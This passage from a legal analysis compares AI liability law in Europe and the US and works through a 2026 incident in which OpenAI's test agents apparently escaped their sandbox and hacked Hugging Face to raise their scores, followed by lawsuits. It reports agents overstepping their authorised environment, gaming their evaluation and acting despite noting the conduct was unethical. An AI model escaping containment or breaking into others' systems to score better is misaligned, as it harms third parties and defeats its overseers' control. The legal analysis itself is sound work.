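The proposal covered any victim and any kind of damage that national law compensated, so it would not have excluded the physiotherapist for using her files for work. But it would have helped her less than it would have helped Marta. An agent that tidies cloud storage is probably not high-risk, so she probably could not have obtained a disclosure order and would have had to prove somebody's fault without one. A court might then have presumed that the fault led to the deletion, but only if it found the link excessively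 difficult to prove.

Legislators set the proposal aside until they had agreed the AI Act, whose definitions it borrowed. In July 2024 the Commission had to send governments a rewritten text, the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to match the final Act. A study for Parliament that September recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models and to software as a whole. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI rules in a speech at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks that the speech may have influenced the Commission but that the proposal was already in trouble.

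Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the withdrawal meant a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only the largest technology companies. Parliament's consumer protection committee thought a directive "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. That December, the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

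The argument resumed after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament on 22 October that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" among national governments. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted to bring the directive back. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a broader act that would also cover testing and development. That matters because the agents in the summer's incidents were often still being tested. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

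The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, replies that a fine can punish a company without compensating the person it harmed. He is right, and the dispute is over whether national courts can compensate that person. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement, which would still need the support of the governments that blocked the original.

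### Proposals in Washington

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would declare AI systems to be products, settling a question on which judges in Florida and California disagree, and let injured people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. The bill's definition of harm appears to include financial loss, which state product law usually excludes. States could still give victims more protection.

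A year later, senators from both parties argued that the makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability when people misuse them. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they thought this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc notes that Altman raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

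In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Most American liability law is state law, so a broad override could displace both section 1714.46 and the states' judge-made rules, even if Congress put no right to compensation in their place.

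| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treat AI as a product under federal law | Neither chamber appears to have voted on it |
| Senators' push | Make developers and users liable for misuse | No law has followed |
| Altman's framework | Make some developers liable for models capable of cyberattacks | An idea without a published bill |
| Anthropic's bill | Regulate the riskiest models and override some state laws | A draft under revision |

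### Does AI need its own statute?

Opponents of the European directive often said general law was enough. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member of the European Parliament who had heard from many companies and organisations that "there is no known case" that existing law does not cover. The Air Canada ruling supports this view, since the tribunal needed no AI statute to reject the airline's excuse. Euronews later reported that technology companies also say the revised product liability rules already cover AI.

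The absence of known cases is weak evidence, as it was for software under the 1985 directive. People who cannot find out what a system did seldom sue. The new product directive also leaves out discrimination, pure economic loss and data used for work, so Marta and the physiotherapist would both depend on national fault rules. Those rules exist, and France's cover almost any kind of loss, so the opponents are right that few victims lack a legal basis for a claim, though victims have a harder time getting evidence.

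Another objection is that statutory definitions become outdated. The Liability Directive, for example, borrowed its categories from a draft AI Act and needed rewriting before any vote. Its strongest presumptions depended on duties for high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed a core part of the AI Act. Kyle Graham describes a law with the same weakness, which required motorists to stop for frightened horses.

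Legislators can reduce this problem by regulating less of the technology. California's definition is broad enough that it will likely cover new kinds of models. That breadth is workable because the section only removes a defense. If the same definition triggered strict liability, it would apply even to spam filters. Frattone suggests rules for all software, since a simple program can also do serious harm and leave its victim unable to explain how it happened. German law on car keepers has lasted for over a century partly because it does not specify who or what does the driving.

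The strongest objection to the newer proposals is that strict liability could curtail open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Kahn (2026) gives this warning in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, which compares strict liability for AI companies to the rule for people who keep tigers. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, withdraw access and add the cost of accidents to its price. A developer that gives a model away can do none of these things, which puts it in a position similar to DuPont's as a supplier of implant materials.

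Supporters can answer that without liability, the victim usually bears the cost of the harm. If a model is free only because strangers bear the losses from its accidents, its price is misleading. This argument is strong where the developer could have prevented the harm before release, but weak where a criminal removed the model's safeguards afterwards. Altman's threshold would spare most open models, which cannot carry out cyberattacks on their own, but would affect those that can, including the models he blames for "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". He heads a company that sells access to closed models, so he has an interest in where the threshold is set.

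Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for whatever a law firm does with its model may prefer to sell legal services itself and control how the model is used. Limiting strict liability to harm that the developer was best placed to prevent would weaken that incentive. But judges would then have to decide in each case who was best placed, which would bring back much of the uncertainty the statute was meant to remove.

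European opponents raise the same worry more generally, arguing that extra liability would discourage innovation and investment. The think tank CEPS replies in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) that dropping the AI Liability Directive denied businesses the legal certainty they need to innovate. Lagodinsky (2025), a Green member of the European Parliament, makes a similar reply in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*. But the directive would have provided only part of that certainty, harmonising the rules of proof while leaving each country to define fault. Frattone therefore concludes that companies would still have needed local lawyers and that victims lost more than businesses did from the withdrawal.

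### Speed, predictability and reach, with the failures counted

A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Three years later, Britain had a general rule on compensation in force, before any cars it covered were on British roads. California moved faster, with a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two years after the Air Canada ruling. BillTrack50's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on 24 January 2025 and became law on 13 October.

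Those dates make legislatures look better than they should, because they leave out bills that failed. The British, German and Californian laws and the European and American proposals make ten attempts in total. Five became law, four of them about vehicles. The European Commission spent seven years on its directive, from the expert group to the withdrawal, and victims gained nothing. Congress has passed none of the four proposals before it. The record of court decisions is similarly incomplete, because it leaves out lawsuits that settle before anyone appeals.

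The vehicle statutes are the most predictable, since any lawyer can tell an injured person who will pay. Section 1714.46 is predictable when a defendant only blames the machine, but uncertain when the defendant argues that nobody could have foreseen what the machine did. Unfinished proposals also create uncertainty. From 2022 to 2025, European companies had to plan for presumptions that never became law, and they still do not know whether Parliament will persuade the Commission to revive them.

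Section 1714.46 has the widest reach but settles the least. The British scheme would suit agents well in principle, because the insurer would pay first and then have to work out what the software had done. But it depends on compulsory insurance and a public record of which vehicles are self-driving. Tom can find Priya's insurer from her number plate, but he could not trace an agent that way, and no law requires the architects to insure theirs.

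## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion under case law and under statute

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data that would raise their scores. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or enter anyone else's servers.

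Hugging Face had nothing to do with the agents' task. The agents obtained confidential information, including credentials for its live systems, and its own staff had to detect and stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it was unclear in July whether they had also taken customers' data. The known harm is therefore mostly staff time and repairs. Others filed the first lawsuits. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted a way to hold AI companies accountable for such mistakes but did not plan to sue for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

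### A nonprofit sues

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September 2026. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to CNBC, as cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access statute of 1987, which forbids accessing another's computers, or causing them to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". The statute lets the owner of the computers claim compensation, including the cost of checking what an intruder altered, but gives outsiders no claim. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which goes back to 1933. That law lets anyone who has lost money or property through a business practice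 ask a court to stop the practice if it breaks another law. Private claimants cannot win damages under it, and LASST asks only for an injunction and its lawyers' fees.

LASST must show a loss of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's argument that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's ordinary work.

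LASST also relies on California's section 1714.46, which bars a defendant from pleading that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This may help LASST less than it seems to, because the section concerns harm to the claimant and the agents harmed Hugging Face. LASST therefore has to persuade the judge that its own diverted hours also count as harm. More importantly, LASST has to prove OpenAI's knowledge under the computer-access statute, and OpenAI can deny that it knew without pleading that its AI acted autonomously.

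LASST's answer is that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Its best evidence is probably the timing. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI took offline an internal system that the agents had compromised on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems three days later. If OpenAI's staff understood what had happened to the internal system, they at least knew that the agents could misbehave on a large scale, but not necessarily that they would break into another company.

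Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the US Justice Department, doubts that a court would accept this argument. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he says in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Some of the agents had written in their reasoning that their actions were out of scope and unethical. If employees had written that, a court could probably treat their knowledge as the company's, but no equivalent rule is settled for software.

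Perplexity, which Amazon sued over its shopping agent, knew where the agent was going and argued that it had permission. OpenAI can hardly claim that its agents had permission, so the dispute in the Hugging Face case is over what the company knew.

Even if LASST wins, little might change, because the main injunction it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, itself or through its agents. After another escape, the two sides would again argue over whether OpenAI had acted knowingly. LASST's second argument avoids that question, since the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are unfair but lawful. LASST says it is unfair for OpenAI to make others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions, and alludes to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to improve their cyber defences.

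### California sues

California sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the intrusion. Fifteen states had jointly demanded explanations from OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

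The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about the company's safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of an escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. Whether OpenAI ignored or missed the signs would matter a great deal to LASST, since a company that missed them was careless but did not know of the escape. The state does not need to prove which happened, because neither of its claims requires proof that OpenAI meant its agents to break in anywhere.

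One claim is unfair competition, based partly on deception, as in the eight states' suits over ChatGPT. The other is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as a clear road or a clean river. Judges developed the law of nuisance, and California's legislature wrote it into the state's Civil Code in 1872. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. OpenAI will probably answer that the agents attacked one private company, whereas lead paint was on the walls of many houses. The state's reply is that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next.

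California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law limits to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted the eighty losses of control as eighty violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted every misleading communication to a customer, the maximum could be enormous. Courts counted violations that way in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, and the company had to pay California about $300 million.

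OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state's suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI is not excused because other labs have the same problem, just as a polluter is not excused because others pollute the same river. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

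### What case law alone would give the victim

Delangue could still change his mind and sue, since the computer-access statute gives the owner of the computers three years to do so. Suppose he did, and California had no statute on the subject. Suppose also, using invented figures, that Hugging Face spent $300,000 restoring servers the agents had altered and $900,000 finding out what data the agents had accessed, and lost $800,000 when customers left.

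In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have good evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, allegedly overlooked warnings, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI could answer that nobody can measure hacking skill with the filters on, and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. But negligence law does not require the exact flaw to have been foreseeable, and the environment was built to contain hacking agents because someone foresaw that they might escape.

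The kind of loss is a harder problem. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses near Los Angeles that lost income when a large gas leak drove their customers away. Hugging Face has a stronger claim because the agents entered its own systems, and a judge might treat the $300,000 as property damage and some of the rest as its consequence. A cautious lawyer would still tell Hugging Face to expect only the $300,000. If the jury then put a fifth of the fault on Hugging Face for letting its credentials leak, the company would receive $240,000 of its $2 million loss.

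Hugging Face could also sue for trespass to chattels (interference with movable property), a claim American lawyers have used against intrusive software for decades. In 2000 a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge, a website that compared online auctions, to stop using automated programs to collect data from eBay. Three years later the California Supreme Court narrowed the tort. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff, and Intel complained of the working time they wasted. The court held, by four votes to three, that he had not committed the tort because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked.

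Agents impair servers when they take control of them and force the owner to rebuild them, so Hugging Face would pass the impairment test that Intel failed. But trespass also requires intentional interference. Bidder's Edge chose eBay as a target and sent its programs there, while OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face themselves. To find OpenAI liable for trespass, a court would have to treat the agents' choice as OpenAI's, or hold that running hacking agents where they might reach the internet is intentional enough, which would extend intent to cover carelessness.

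Liability for abnormally dangerous activities would avoid the question of intention, because it applies however careful the defendant was. It goes back to an English case of the 1860s, *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable without any carelessness on his part. American courts later applied the idea to activities such as blasting. Under the second Restatement of tort law they weigh six factors:

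- how great the risk of harm is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk;
- how unusual the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

Testing AI agents on hacking without filters is unusual, but the strict liability claim is most likely to fail on the third factor, whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In 1990 Richard Posner, a federal judge, decided a case about a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, leaving a small railway company with a clean-up bill of nearly $1 million. He refused to impose strict liability because the leak must have come from somebody's carelessness and ordinary care would have prevented it, so negligence law was enough. California's allegations raise the same problem. If the attack happened because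 OpenAI tested its agents in a flawed environment without oversight, a better environment and more oversight would have prevented it. Stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless would therefore weaken a claimant's case for strict liability.

OpenAI could weaken its position by arguing that no lab yet knows how to control such agents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told KQED that the company seemed to be saying it did not know how to prevent a repeat. A court that believed this would have a strong reason to impose strict liability, since care would not be enough to prevent harm. But a later Restatement limits the rule to activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm. Agents that can break into a hospital or a power grid may carry that risk, though this intrusion caused no physical harm.

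The popular comparison with a tiger is slightly misleading. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for not locking its cage. Failing to lock the cage is negligence, but under the traditional rule on wild animals, the owner is liable even if the cage was locked and the tiger bent the bars.

### The employee who strays from the job

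Hugging Face's most inventive argument would treat the agents like employees. A bakery has to pay when its driver causes an accident at work, and courts have long had to decide whether employers are also liable when workers go beyond their instructions. In 1834 an English judge held that a master is not liable if his servant was "on a frolic of his own". In 1862, however, a London omnibus company had to pay when one of its drivers pulled across a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had given its drivers printed instructions not to obstruct other buses. The driver had disobeyed in order to win passengers for his employer.

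In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The court reasoned that the auditor, who resented the company for disciplining him, was pursuing a personal vendetta.

On these precedents, OpenAI's agents resemble the omnibus driver much more than the auditor. They had no grudge or private purpose, and they broke the rules to do better at the task OpenAI had set. One reason the law makes employers pay is to discourage them from rewarding results without watching how their workers get them. Yao's proposal to ask at what point an agent left its authorised task would need adjusting here, because these agents left the place where they were supposed to work but kept working on the task. OpenAI is liable if the test is the purpose of the act, but may not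 be if the test is the limits of the authorisation. The omnibus company, however, lost despite having set clear limits.

The analogy fails at an earlier stage under present law, because software cannot commit the wrong that an employer would be liable for. The American Restatement on agency, published in 2006, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A person who uses an instrument is liable for what he does with it only if he was careless or acted deliberately, so the claim would again be one of negligence or trespass. A court could hold that a company is liable for its AI agent's conduct wherever it would be liable for an employee's. That would be as large a change as *MacPherson*, with fewer precedents to support it than Cardozo had.

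### The same intrusion in Europe

Suppose the agents had broken into a similar company in Lyon after the 2024 directive began to apply. The company could claim nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, but an individual user of the platform might have a claim. If the agents had deleted the only copy of bird recordings that Inès, an amateur naturalist, kept there for pleasure, the directive would cover her loss of private data. If they had only copied her files, she would have to rely on data protection law.

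Inès would then have to answer OpenAI's defence that it never supplied the agents to anyone. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Inès could argue that OpenAI's business includes testing, and that the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a person who develops a product for their own use. OpenAI would reply that a test is meant to find out whether a product is fit to supply. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, but KQED reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable, unreleased one. If customers were already using some version of Sol, Inès could say that it was on the market, although no customer had the version with its filters switched off.

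A law about products therefore offers little to people harmed by a developer's unreleased models, which are often its most dangerous. Even the rule that keeps a manufacturer responsible for whatever remains in its control applies only after it has supplied the product.

French custody of things has no such condition. Whoever had the use, direction and control of the thing when it did the damage is liable, and OpenAI had all three. The difficulty that the architects posed, of splitting custody between the user and the builder, does not arise here because one company built the agents, ran them and set their task. OpenAI could not easily plead *force majeure*, since nothing external to it caused the escape. The company in Lyon could claim its whole loss, including business from the customers who left, because French law does not exclude pure economic loss as a category.

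The remaining doubt is whether an agent is legally a thing. A lawyer in Lyon might avoid that question by arguing that the thing in OpenAI's custody was its computers, which are physical objects. A court might find this artificial, because the computers worked perfectly. The company would still have a claim for ordinary fault under the Civil Code. It would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, as in California, but if it succeeded, it would recover far more than Hugging Face could count on recovering in California.

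In Germany, a claim for carelessness normally requires damage to an interest that the civil code lists, such as property. The altered servers would qualify if Hugging Face owned them. For the rest of its loss, it could rely on a right that judges have added to the list, the right to run an established business without interference, which they limit to interference aimed at the business itself. In 1958 the Bundesgerichtshof rejected a claim over a factory that had stopped work because a digger had cut the power cable, since the cable could have served anyone. An intrusion into a particular company's servers is much more obviously aimed at that company, but OpenAI would answer that its own carelessness was not aimed at anyone.

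Proof might be easier. The fowl-pest rule on the burden of proof covers products that somebody has supplied, but the reason for it, that an outsider cannot investigate, applies at least as well to a closed test that only OpenAI could observe. German law gives a defence to employers who supervise their workers carefully. Even if a court applied this defence by analogy, it might not protect OpenAI, because a developer that learned of its agents' conduct from their victim would struggle to prove careful supervision. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, has argued that the law should treat autonomous software as an assistant and hold its user responsible for its wrongs, but German courts would first have to accept that software can act wrongfully.

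### The claims side by side

The first two rows of the table cover the two real suits, which concern LASST and California. The other rows cover these claims as if the company the agents broke into were suing.

| Claim | Source of the rule | Likely outcome | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST: unfair competition | Californian statutes of 1933 and 1987 | Could fail before trial | Whether LASST lost anything, and what OpenAI knew |
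| California: nuisance and unfair competition | Civil Code of 1872, statute of 1933 | Deception is the safer claim | Whether a risk to unknown victims is a nuisance |
| Computer access | Californian statute of 1987 | Covers the cost of investigating, if it succeeds | Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly" |
| Negligence | American precedent | Pays for altered servers | Whether other losses count |
| Interference with property | American precedent | Probably fails | Whose intention matters |
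| Abnormally dangerous activity | English and American precedent | Probably fails | Whether care could have made the tests safe |
| Employee analogy | Precedent, if a court extended it | Fails at present | Whether software can commit a wrong |
| 2024 directive | European statute | Fails | None for a company |
| French custody of things | Rule judges built on a code | Fair chance of full recovery | Whether an agent is a thing |
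| French fault | Code | Probably succeeds | What a careful lab would have done |
| German fault | Code, with rights and proof rules added by judges | Fair chance | Whether the harm was aimed at the business |

French law gives the best results for Hugging Face, partly through a rule made by judges, even though France is a civil-law country. The newest statute, the directive, gives the worst result because its legislators had consumers and finished products in mind. California's computer-access statute would help Hugging Face more than any American precedent, since it expressly compensates the kind of cost that American courts have been most reluctant to compensate.

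### Why statutes came first

California is a common-law state whose courts have a long record of bold tort judgments, yet both suits over the intrusion rest on statutes. The simplest explanation is that only an injured party can bring an ordinary tort claim, and the injured party did not want to sue. A legislature can give a claim to others, and California's gave one to the state and a more limited one to private claimants who have lost something themselves.

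The computer-access statute and the Unfair Competition Law predate AI agents by decades, and the nuisance provision is older than the telephone. By contrast, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. According to KQED, developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The general wording of the older statutes reached a new event that the recent, more specific law missed. General wording also has a drawback, because legislators in 1987 wrote "knowingly" with human hackers in mind, and the outcome of LASST's case may depend on applying that word to a company whose software did the hacking.

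Either suit could still produce a precedent. If an appeals court decides what "knowingly" means for a developer whose agents escape, its ruling will bind trial judges throughout California. But a judge could dismiss LASST's case without reaching that question, because the nonprofit lost nothing. California's suit could settle, as the lead paint case did in 2019, nineteen years after it began. No ruling in either suit would decide whether a careless developer owes compensation to a company that its agents break into, which is what Hugging Face needs to know.

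A precedent requires a victim who is willing to sue. Bot Mutiny reports that Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, gave "structural reasons" as the explanation for why Hugging Face has not sued. He may mean that a platform for sharing AI models depends on the goodwill of the companies that make them. Hugging Face's loss is also probably small compared with the cost of fighting OpenAI through two appeals, and a precedent would benefit later victims more than Hugging Face.

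Other victims might sue. According to Constantin, LASST's complaint lists an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code, and others on Australian government websites. Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked three organisations, as Tucker reports, and Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. Any of these victims may have the same reasons as Hugging Face for staying out of court, but their insurers have fewer. An insurer that pays for the clean-up after such an attack can normally take over the victim's claim, and it has a reason to want a judgment because it expects to pay for the next attack too.
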